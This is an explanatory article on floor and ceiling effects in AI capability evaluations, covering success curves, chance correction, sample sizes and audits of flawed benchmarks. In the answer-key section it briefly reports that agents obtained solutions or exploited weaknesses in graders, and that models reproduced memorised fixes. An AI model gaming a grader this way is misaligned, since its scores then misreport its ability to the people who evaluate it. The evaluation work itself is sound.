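# Floor and ceiling effects in AI capability evaluations

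## What floor and ceiling effects are, and how they hide a difference

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system, or a person working with one, can do. Evaluators often care less about the score itself than about what changes it. For example, they may want to know whether a model solves more problems with a search tool than without one, or whether people get further with an AI assistant than with the internet alone. To find out, they give the same test in both settings, called conditions, and compare the results. Each scored question or task is an item. Accuracy is the share of items scored as correct or, when everyone works on one long task, the share of people who complete it.

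Accuracy cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a test that is much too hard or much too easy pushes both conditions being compared toward the same limit. A floor effect occurs when scores are so close to the lowest attainable value that real differences no longer show, and a ceiling effect occurs when they are that close to the highest. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, take the word "bunching" from an older dictionary of statistics to describe how values crowd together at the end of the scale, where the score no longer changes with the ability it is meant to measure.

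Vocabulary tests for small children are prone to floor effects. Zhu and Gonzalez (2017), in *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores*, studied preschool children from low-income Mexican-American families in a randomized trial of a shared-book reading programme. They found floor effects in both vocabulary tests, one of words the children understood and one of words they could produce. An analysis that ignored the floor tended to overstate the standard errors. Accounting for the floor hardly changed the estimates, but it reduced the standard errors, and statistically significant results appeared.

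A floor effect may also have hidden a difference in a trial of AI assistance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either large language models (LLMs) and the internet or the internet alone. Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. They calculated that, at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The LLM group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated the effect on a typical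 task at about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is likely but no benefit remains possible.

A difference can still show when only one condition scores near the floor. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also compared novices with and without LLMs, this time on biology problems at a computer. Accuracy without LLMs was about 5%, as low as the completion rates in the laboratory trial, but with LLMs it rose to over 17%, which was clear of the floor.

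### A hidden difference or no difference

When two conditions both score at the floor, they may be equally good, or one may be better but the test is too hard to show it. An easier test would give similar scores in the first case and different scores in the second. Equal scores at the ceiling are ambiguous in the same way, so equal scores at either extreme are not enough on their own to tell whether the conditions differ.

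A score can also reach a limit without hiding a difference. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, treat a score at the ceiling as a stand-in for a higher true value that the scale could not record. They distinguish this from a performance asymptote, the best that participants can actually do, which is a true value. If a model adds two-digit numbers without error, its 100% hides nothing from an evaluator who wanted to measure two-digit addition, but it may hide differences from one who wanted to measure arithmetic in general.

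A second set of items can sometimes show why scores bunch together. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), language models acting as judges gave bunched scores to gold references, the exemplary answers that evaluators normally compare a system's output with. The judges might have been unable to tell good texts from bad, or the references might have been too similar in quality to tell apart. A subset of the judges then graded real machine translations and summaries, and every one of them gave a lower average score and a wider spread. The wider spread alone could be noise, but noise does not easily explain why every judge gave a lower average to texts that ought to be worse.

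Šimkovic and Träuble describe a case from psychology that remains disputed. In 2008 Schnall reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words related to cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and Schnall replied that its participants had given too many maximum ratings for a difference to appear. Other researchers reanalysed the data with rank-based tests, with the extreme ratings removed, and with models built for censored scores, and still found no significant effect. In one simulation, the replication had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting the original effect despite the ceiling. Together these results are fairly strong evidence that the ceiling was not the whole explanation, though the parties never agreed on how to measure its impact.

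### The success curve

How much a limit hides depends on how close the scores are to it, and a simple curve makes this exact:

success = c + (1 − c) × logistic(ability − difficulty)

Here success is the probability of a right answer. Ability describes the model or person in a given condition, and difficulty describes the item. Both are on the same scale, so only the gap between them matters. A useful tool raises ability, and an easier version of the task lowers difficulty. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts the gap x, ability minus difficulty, into a number between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, 0.007 when ability is five units below difficulty, and 0.993 when it is five units above. The remaining term, c, is the chance level, which is the accuracy that guessing alone would reach, such as 25% with four options. Because guessing already gives a success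 rate of c, only the remaining 1 − c depends on ability.

The curve comes from item response theory, the branch of psychology that models how test-takers of different ability answer items of different difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies it to language models and adds a number for each item that multiplies the gap, which sets how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The simpler form above fixes that number at 1. The curve describes a single item. A test averages many such curves, so its curve climbs more gradually, but it also flattens at both ends.

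The natural unit for the gap is the log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 1 at 50% accuracy, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which gives 0, about 1.1 and about 2.2 for those accuracies. Unlike accuracy, log-odds have no upper or lower limit. When c = 0, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, so one more unit of ability adds one to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the model's starting ability.

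What that unit does to accuracy is another matter. The following figures are arithmetic from the curve with c = 0.

| Log-odds before and after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 → −3.6 | 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| −2.2 → −1.2 | 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 0 → 1 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 2.2 → 3.2 | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 4.6 → 5.6 | 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

On a test of 200 items, the same improvement yields about 46 more right answers from a start of 50%, about three from a start of 1% and about one from a start of 99%. This is the main reason evaluators try to keep accuracy in every condition between roughly 10% and 90%. The gains from 10% and 90% differ only because both rows show a step upwards. A step of one unit down from 90% lowers accuracy to 77%, mirroring the rise from 10% to 23%.

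Log-odds also help in reading published results. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate than the control group. This figure is probably a ratio of odds. Starting from an accuracy of 5%, multiplying the odds by 4.16 gives 18%, which fits the reported accuracies better than the 21% from multiplying the accuracy itself.

Uneven compression can also distort a comparison between two gaps. Suppose every model scores one log-odds unit higher in a language with plenty of training text than in a language with little. A small model might score 73% in the first language and 50% in the second, and a large model 96% and 90%. The language gap would seem to narrow as models grow, although it stayed the same on the log-odds scale. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) checks for this in a study of mathematics problems, where a quarter of model-language pairs exceeded 90%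 accuracy. The estimate of how much model size weakens the effect of a language's resources shrank from −0.265 to −0.188 as the analysis removed the ceiling. The researchers attribute roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent effect to the ceiling and consider the rest real.

Treating a step from 1% to 2.7% as the same improvement as a step from 50% to 73% assumes a logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves fit test results about as well and would space the steps somewhat differently. The argument about hidden differences still holds, because it depends only on the curve flattening at the ends, and all of these curves do.

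### When the limits are not 0% and 100%

Guessing raises the floor. With four options and c = 0.25, by the same arithmetic, the step from 10% to 23% becomes one from 32.5% to 42.4%, and the step from 1% to 2.7% becomes one from 25.8% to 27.0%. A score of 26% is therefore at the floor, even though it is well above zero. The height of the floor depends heavily on the format of the items. Some of the biology benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used ask for every correct statement in a list of 4 to 10, and coin-flipping gets a whole list right 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten.

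For some measures, the floor has to be measured because the test format doesn't determine it. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares the action sequences a tool-using AI agent produces when given the same task in different languages. Even unrelated sequences resemble each other somewhat, so the researchers shuffled the pairing of tasks and sequences and measured the remaining agreement. It was about 0.56, and as high as 0.95 for short sequences.

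Even on plain multiple-choice items, c may reflect something other than random guessing. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) cautions that a language model's lower limit may come from answering habits, prompt conventions or memorised material. Adding c also does not always improve the curve. It helped consistently on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On WinoGrande, a set of two-option pronoun puzzles, the version without c reproduced the models' accuracy more closely, although it also used at least twice as many items. One divided by the number of options is a sensible first value for c, but it is still an assumption about the model.

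The ceiling is often lower than 100%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists human error in labelling the correct answers among the things that make benchmark scores unreliable. If 5 answer keys in 100 are wrong, a flawless model scores 95%, unless it repeats the mistakes. A grader that rejects one right answer in ten lowers the ceiling to 90%. Two excellent models may then both score 90%, and a reader can't tell from the score alone that they have reached a ceiling. Replacing the 1 in the curve with a lower upper limit d accounts for such cases: success = c + (d − c) × logistic(ability − difficulty). With c = 0.25 and d = 0.95, a hopeless model and a perfect one are 70 percentage points apart.

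Randomness in the system can lower the ceiling too. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* ran the same agent twice in the same language, changing only the random seed, and the agent's agreement with itself was only 0.63 to 0.80. Agreement between different languages therefore can't fairly be expected to reach 1.

### Correcting for chance

A raised floor makes raw accuracies hard to compare across tests, and chance correction puts the zero back where it belongs:

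chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

After the correction for guessing, random guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect result scores 1. A model that answers 40% of four-option items correctly gets (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. The correction removes the guessing part of the success curve and leaves logistic(ability − difficulty), so the log-odds of 0.20, about −1.4, equal ability minus difficulty. A score below chance becomes negative, so its log-odds are undefined.

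When the number of options varies, the evaluator can correct each item for guessing separately, as *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual art, does. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 / (K − 1), where K is the number of options, so the penalty is a third of a point with four options and a full point with two. The corrected score is the average over all items. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on sensor data from industrial robots, reports that none of six LLMs scored above 50% on its structured questions after correction. On four-option items alone, a corrected 50% would be a raw score of 62.5%.

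The correction can change a conclusion, as in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, where it reversed which of two smaller models behaved more consistently across languages. But it cannot recover a difference hidden by the floor effect, because dividing by 1 − c increases the gap between two conditions and the random error in that gap by the same factor. Suppose a model answers 200 four-option items and scores 28% without a tool and 31% with it. The corrected scores are 4% and 8%, which looks like a doubling, but the model gave only 6 more right answers with the tool (62 instead of 56), a difference that chance alone often produces.

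## Why evaluators aim for accuracies between 10% and 90%

The 10% to 90% band is a rule of thumb for keeping the number of test items manageable. Evaluators can still detect an improvement outside it, but the number of items they need grows quickly as accuracy approaches the floor or ceiling.

### How much one item tells

Each right or wrong answer gives some information about a model's ability. The usual statistical measure of this, Fisher information, depends on how steeply the success rate p rises with ability and how much the answers vary by chance.

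information = slope² / variance

The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p). The slope of the success curve without guessing is also p(1 − p), so the information is p(1 − p) too. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer formula that allows for guessing and for items that even the best models sometimes fail. Without those complications, it reduces to p(1 − p).

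An item therefore gives 0.25 units of information at 50% accuracy, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and 0.0099 at 1% or 99%. The decline is slow at first because p(1 − p) equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², so the loss grows with the square of the distance from 50%. An item loses only 4% of its information at 40% accuracy and 16% at 30%. Near 0% or 100%, the information is roughly proportional to the distance from that limit, so a fall in accuracy from 2% to 1% roughly halves it. Information adds up across items, so an evaluator needs about 280 items at 10% accuracy, or about 2,500 at 1%, to measure ability as precisely as 100 items do at 50%.

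Scores near 0% or 100% are less noisy in percentage points than scores in the middle. On 180 items, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 3.7 points at 50% accuracy and 1.2 points at 97.5%. But an improvement of one log-odds unit adds 23 points at 50% and only 1.6 at 97.5%, so the difference shrinks faster than the noise. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) gives some evidence of how reliable small leads are near 100%. It split saved answers from MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, into halves. Among pairs of models that both scored at least 171 out of 180 on the first half and were one answer apart, 24 of 32 kept their order on the second half and 8 reversed it. A one-answer lead predicted the order on the second half better than a coin flip, though the 32 comparisons are not independent because they came from only six splits of the same answers.

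Matching items to a model's ability also reduces the number of items needed in practice. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a method that selects items for each model according to its estimated ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the method gave more valid and less variable results with fifty times fewer items. Selecting items this way reduced the variance, and scoring the answers with item response theory improved the validity.

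### From information to sample size

Suppose that an evaluator gives one set of items to a model without a tool and a separate set to the same model with it. The standard approximation for the number of items per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The table applies the formula to an improvement of one log-odds unit.

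| Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool | Information per item at the start | Items per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.0099 | 1,008 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.0475 | 218 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 0.09 | 121 |
| 20% | 40.5% | 0.16 | 75 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 0.25 | 66 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 0.16 | 139 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 0.09 | 272 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 0.0475 | 540 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.0099 | 2,689 |

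Between 10% and 90%, evaluators need about four times as many items at the least efficient accuracy as at the most efficient one. They need eight times as many at 95% and about forty times as many at 99%.

The formula approximates the distribution of right answers with a bell curve, which works poorly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. At 1% accuracy, for example, 200 items yield two right answers on average, and the count can't fall below zero. The figures for 1% and 99% are therefore rough, and an evaluator who has to work at those accuracies should use an exact test or a simulation.

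The same arithmetic applies to trials with human participants. At the completion rate that Hong and colleagues had planned for their laboratory trial's control group, detecting an improvement of one log-odds unit takes about 78 people per group, roughly the number they had. At the rate the control group actually reached, it takes about 171 per group.

Every row of the table describes an improvement. For a change that lowers accuracy, the figures are reversed, and the problem arises when the starting accuracy is near the floor. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave LLMs a graduate economics exam and measured the effect of adding irrelevant information to the tasks. A model that never solved a task in its original form could not do worse on the altered version, so that model-task pair counted as zero in the average effect. The paper therefore also estimated the effect without the tasks that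 a model had rarely solved.

### When both conditions use the same items

Most evaluations of AI systems give both conditions the same items, which can considerably reduce the number of items needed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to check whether a language model loses accuracy when engineers make it cheaper to run. It adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which counts only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the cheaper version is just as good, each of these items is equally likely to favor either version, so the test checks whether the split is further from even than chance would explain.

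Kübler and colleagues calculate that when both accuracies are around 50% and the two conditions disagree on 10% of the items, treating the scores as independent overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. The paired comparison therefore needs only about a fifth as many items. Pairing helps because items that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other. If all items were equally hard and the answers varied only by chance, pairing would not help.

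Having models answer each item several times also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-item test, on which the score of a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The smallest detectable difference between two typical models is about 8 points with pairing alone, and between 2 and 4 points if the several answers to each item are also averaged.

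The band still matters when results are paired. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least six disagreements, even if all of them favour the tool, because five coin flips all land the same way 6% of the time. If every disagreement does favour the tool, an improvement of one unit produces six disagreements in about 26 items when accuracy starts at 50%, 45 items when it starts at 10%, and 99 items when it starts at 90%. It takes about 360 items from a start of 1% and about 950 from 99%. These numbers of items produce six disagreements only on average, so a reliable test needs somewhat more.

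Kübler and colleagues conclude that evaluators should remove items on which the two versions are unlikely to disagree. Running such items costs money but doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio. By predicting which items these were, they could shrink MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, by almost half and keep most of the disagreements. However, accuracy on the remaining items no longer measures the model's performance on the whole benchmark.

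### Where the band comes from

The 10% to 90% band appears to be a working convention. No recognised source seems to derive these two numbers, and related studies use other limits, often for other purposes.

The closest thing to a direct test of the band is in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026), which applies it to single items. In each of four categories, such as following constrained instructions and refusing harmful requests, nine LLMs attempted each of 500 candidate items 40 times. The paper compared 14 rules for discarding uninformative items. Five of the rules kept items whose average success rate across the nine models fell within a set range (5–95%, 10–90%, 20–80%, 30–70% or 40–60%). The 10–90% rule preserved between 80% and 89% of the information, depending on the category, with 135 to 360 of the 500 items. The 40–60% rule preserved only 19%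 to 31%. A narrow range discards many useful items, as the slow decline of p(1 − p) around 50% would suggest.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless settled on a different rule, which keeps an item if at least one model's own success rate lies between 20% and 80%. This rule preserved 92% to 96% of the information. They chose it because an average across models can hide saturation. If eight models always pass an item and one always fails it, the average is 89%, which lies inside the band even though every model scores either 0% or 100%. They could not estimate the difficulty of such an item at all. An average can also mislead when an evaluator compares two conditions, since accuracies of 2% and 98% average 50%, so the band has to apply to each condition separately.

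Similar limits are common in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for good answers. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a filter that keeps problems the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. *QUBRIC* (2026) uses 20% to 50%, on the grounds that a model learns easy examples almost immediately and that very hard ones give few rewards and are unusually noisy. Training without a filter lowered performance on a set of hard prompts by 6.8 percentage points, and the paper concludes that having a filter matters considerably more than its exact limits. Of the ranges tested, 10% to 30% did worst, but it also left fewer than half as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. These filters are meant to improve learning, not measurement, so they support the evaluator's range only by analogy.

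### Older rules that resemble it

Designers of tests for people had rules about difficulty long before language models existed. These rules are also stated as percentages, but the percentages measure something different from the 10% to 90% accuracy band, and readers easily confuse the two.

| Rule | What the percentage counts | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable band | Right answers in one condition, over all items | 10% to 90% |
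| Target range for item difficulty | Test-takers who answer one particular item correctly | Often about 30% to 70% |
| Lord's result | Success rate at which an item tells most about ability | 50% without guessing, higher with it |
| 15% rule | Test-takers with the lowest or highest possible total score | A warning from 15% upwards |

Test designers use a target range of item difficulty to choose items that spread people out, since an item that nearly everyone answers correctly does little to rank them. They can use a fairly narrow range because they can write more items than they need and keep the best. An evaluator needs a wider range because the accuracies of two conditions of different strength must both fall within it.

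The 15% rule is based on how many people score at the end of the scale. Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, applied it to 61 people who answered yes-or-no questions about analogies and everyday physical facts, before comparing them with language models. They set the floor at chance level rather than at zero. Neither test showed a floor or ceiling effect overall. But among the second test's 16 topics, one showed a floor effect (whether one thing is part of another) and three showed a ceiling effect (order of size, order of intensity, and cause and effect). A test can therefore have an acceptable overall result even when some of its parts are too easy or too hard.

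Whether a scale exceeds the 15% threshold also depends on how many answer categories it has. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) includes the 15% rule in a reporting checklist for questionnaires. Floor and ceiling effects stayed below 15% with four answer categories, but one scale exceeded 15% in the human data with merged categories.

The 15% rule flags a ceiling effect when 15% of test-takers get every item right. A bigger problem for AI benchmarks is that the accuracy at which this happens depends on the number of items. If all test-takers are equally able and all items are equally hard, it happens at about 91% accuracy on a 20-item test, close to the 90% limit, but only at about 99% on a 200-item test. A long benchmark can therefore lose most of its power to separate models well before any of them gets a perfect score, and the rule would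 not detect this. The rule also requires a sizeable group of test-takers, which a comparison of one model in two conditions does not have.

### The band when guessing is possible

The limits of 10% and 90% assume that guessing scores zero. For other formats, the evaluator has to reverse the chance correction:

raw accuracy = c + (1 − c) × chance-corrected accuracy

With four options (c = 0.25), guessing-corrected scores of 10% and 90% correspond to raw accuracies of 32.5% and 92.5%. The equivalent raw range is 55% to 95% with two options and 19% to 91% with ten. If faulty answer keys cap accuracy on a four-option test at 95%, the range becomes 32% to 88%, and an evaluator who still uses 92.5% as the upper limit will treat saturated scores between 88% and 92.5% as usable.

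This conversion keeps the same distance between ability and difficulty but reduces the information each item carries, because a right answer to a four-option item may be a lucky guess. When ability is low, lucky guesses make up a large share of the right answers. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, an item at the lower end of the converted band carries 0.021 units of information, less than a quarter of the 0.09 that an open question carries at 10% accuracy. An item at the upper end carries 0.066, nearly three-quarters as much as an open question at 90%.

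The lopsidedness explains a classic result of Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory: guessing moves the most informative success rate above 50%. On the success curve used here, the best rate is

p = (1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4

This gives 50% for c = 0, about 68% for four options and about 81% for two. Part of the increase comes from lucky guesses, which already raise the success rate to 62.5% on a four-option item whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The rest is because the items should be slightly easy for the model, so that fewer of its right answers are guesses.

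Guessing also raises the number of items needed. To detect an improvement of one unit with independent groups, an evaluator needs about 371 four-option items per condition when starting from either end of the converted band. Open questions require 121 from the lower end of their band and 272 from the upper end. Starting from a corrected accuracy of 1%, which is a raw score of 25.75%, the evaluator needs about 19,400 four-option items, compared with 1,008 open questions. Four-option items give at least as much information per item as an open question does at 10% or 90% only when raw accuracy is between about 46% and 89%. It therefore makes sense to stay well above the lower end of the converted band.

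### Whether the cut-off is arbitrary

The 10% cutoff has no mathematical basis, since the information per item changes only gradually around it, from 0.082 at 9% accuracy to 0.098 at 11%. Kübler and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work that treated accuracy losses of 0 to 2% as negligible. They call that margin arbitrary because it ignores the error of the estimates. With enough items, their own test can identify a loss of 0.3% as real.

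A cut-off can also discard useful items. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) counts how many pairs of models each item of a benchmark on Indian financial regulation separates, meaning that one model gets it right and the other wrong. The twelve models form 66 pairs, and 148 of the 406 items separate none of them. An item that k of the twelve models answer correctly separates k(12 − k) pairs, which is 144 × p(1 − p), so the count follows the same curve as the information. An item that 11 models answer correctly lies above 90% but still separates 11 pairs, and a strict limit would discard it along with the items that separate none.

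*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) sets no limits on accuracy. Its researchers calculated a range of plausible ranks for each of 15 models in each subject of a benchmark, then dropped any subject in which at least 14 models could plausibly rank in the top three. This removed 27 subjects and left 30. Because they used the same data to select subjects and rank models, they allotted 30% of the permitted error rate to selection and 70% to ranking. They still had to choose a definition of an uninformative subject, but theirs is based directly on whether the models can be told apart.

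For comparing two conditions, the most useful alternative is to state the smallest difference the test can reliably detect, which is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference for the same 5% level and 80% power as before. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating this figure before deciding whether an evaluation with a fixed number of questions is worth running. In its worked example, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

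The figure can mislead if given only in percentage points. The next table shows the smallest detectable improvement with 200 open-ended questions per condition and independent groups.

| Starting accuracy | Smallest detectable accuracy with the tool | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2% | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 19.9% | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 63.7% | 13.7 | 0.6 |
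| 90% | 96.9% | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| 99% | none | – | – |

The test is about three times less sensitive to differences in ability at 1% accuracy than at 50%, although it seems most sensitive at 1% when gains are measured in percentage points. It can detect a gain of 5 points there. From 99%, it cannot reliably detect any improvement, because a perfect score is only one point higher. Evaluators should therefore report the smallest detectable difference on both scales, or at least state the starting accuracy with it.

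The standard error also has to include every important source of noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studies benchmarks on which a language model grades answers from 0 to 5. The smallest detectable differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median of 60 improvements from published papers was 0.28. Adding items reduces the noise only up to a point, because a single judge's bias toward certain systems remains however many answers it grades. Anand's formula multiplies the standard error by 1.96, so a real difference of exactly the smallest detectable size would reach significance only about half the time. For 80% power, the multiplier would be 2.8 and the smallest detectable differences would be roughly 40% larger.

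To state the smallest detectable difference, an evaluator must still judge which difference is worth detecting. The 10% to 90% band doesn't require that judgement, so it is convenient when an evaluator is choosing a task's difficulty and doesn't yet know how large the effect will be. Once the number of items and the starting accuracy are known, calculating the smallest detectable difference is more informative. For example, 600 items at 95% accuracy are enough to detect an improvement of one unit reliably, but 60 items at 50% are too few.

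## How to detect a floor or a ceiling in evaluation results

All of these calculations assume that a wrong answer means the model could not solve the item. But a score of 0% may come from a tool that never started, and a score stuck at 80% may come from answer keys that reject correct answers. An evaluator should therefore look for faults in the test before deciding that it is too hard or too easy. The evaluator should then compare the score with the floor, check the success rates of individual items and, for a leaderboard, look at the gaps between the top models.

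### False zeros and flawed answer keys

| Fault | Effect on the results | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tool or time-out | Failures, mostly in the condition that uses the tool | Search the logs for error messages |
| Refusal | Failures on items the model could have solved | Read the answers to items with no successes |
| Answer cut off at the length limit | Failures, mostly in the condition with longer answers | Count the answers that reach the limit |
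| Parsing failure | Right answers scored as wrong | Grade a sample by hand |
| Wrong answer key or overly strict test | A ceiling below 100% | Ask experts to review items that strong models fail |
| Leaked solution or weak test | Successes without the ability | Check how the model reached its answer |

Several of these faults affect one condition more than the other, so they can hide a difference even when accuracy is far from 0% or 100%. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems when it answers at once and 80% when it writes out its reasoning, but a quarter of the longer answers are cut off by the length limit. The evaluator records 60% in both conditions and sees no benefit from reasoning.

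Scores alone do not show whether refusals or tool faults affected the results, so someone has to read what the model did. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found both when it reviewed 6,390 records of AI agents at work on its safety tests for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings can also move scores on coding tasks by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, used that paper's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Agents now time out less often, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the length limit.

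Evaluators also have to decide what to do with answers they cannot grade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had to answer without first writing out any reasoning (a "chain of thought", or CoT). On a task of translating plain English into computer commands, the grader's output was unreadable for seven of 131 answers. The evaluators left those answers out and reported 85%. Counting them as wrong would have given about 80%. Leaving them out is reasonable if the grading failures are unrelated to item difficulty, but it inflates the score if they occur mostly on hard items.

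An evaluator can quickly catch many grading faults by submitting the reference solutions, which should score 100%, and blank answers, which should score 0%. On multiple-choice items, a score well below chance is also suspicious, because a model that knows nothing should still guess some answers correctly. Random guessing on 100 four-option items yields 14 or fewer correct answers less than 1% of the time, so a score of 14% more likely reflects a parsing failure or misleading items than a lack of knowledge.

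Flawed answer keys are harder to find. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A model passes a problem only if its code change passes every test, and it cannot see the tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have reflected the limits of the models or of the benchmark. OpenAI picked the 138 problems (27.6%) that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one.

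OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems it audited. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions crashed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit identified about 82 flawed problems out of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of these, the ceiling would be about 83.6%, less than three points above the best score of 80.9%.

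The real ceiling is less clear, because models did pass some of the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, which it knew from the software's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Strict tests therefore lowered scores and memorised solutions raised them, and readers can't tell from a score of 80.9% how much each contributed.

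OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision classed 200 as broken, and software engineers classed 249. If models always failed broken tasks, none could score much above 70%, but the best had reached 80.3%, so at least some broken tasks must be passable. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found similar false successes in its own evaluations, where agents had obtained solutions or exploited weaknesses in the grader. False successes are a particular risk when only one condition includes a search tool, because the tool may find the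 published answer.

A stable ranking does not show that a test is sound. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing the defects raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed their order (the rank correlation was 0.958). The defects had lowered the scores of strong and weak agents alike. Such defects may matter little when an evaluator only wants to rank agents, but they distort estimates of how close an agent is to the ceiling.

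### Comparing a score with the floor

Once the evaluator trusts the grading, a score of zero still leaves room for some ability. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 50 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 5.8%. A model with that success rate would fail all 50 attempts about one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound, here 6%.

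| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The same figures apply at the ceiling. A model that solves all 50 items may have a true success rate as low as 94.2%.

The formula requires independent attempts. Five attempts at each of ten tasks provide less information than 50 attempts at different tasks, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. If the outcomes within a task are almost always the same, the bound is close to the 26% for ten attempts. Fifty attempts at a single task give a bound of 5.8%, but only for that task.

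When both conditions score zero, the bound applies to each, so a large relative difference can remain hidden. If a tool raises the true success rate tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, 50 attempts per condition will produce no successes in either condition about 6% of the time.

On items that allow guessing, the evaluator needs to know whether a score is better than chance. A score counts as above chance if guessing alone would do as well or better less than 5% of the time. With 20 items and a 10% chance of guessing each one correctly, guessing yields four or more right answers 13% of the time and five or more 4% of the time, so a model needs at least five right answers to score above chance.

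| Chance level | Right answers needed out of 20 | Right answers needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 16 |
| 25% | 9 | 33 |
| 50% | 15 | 59 |

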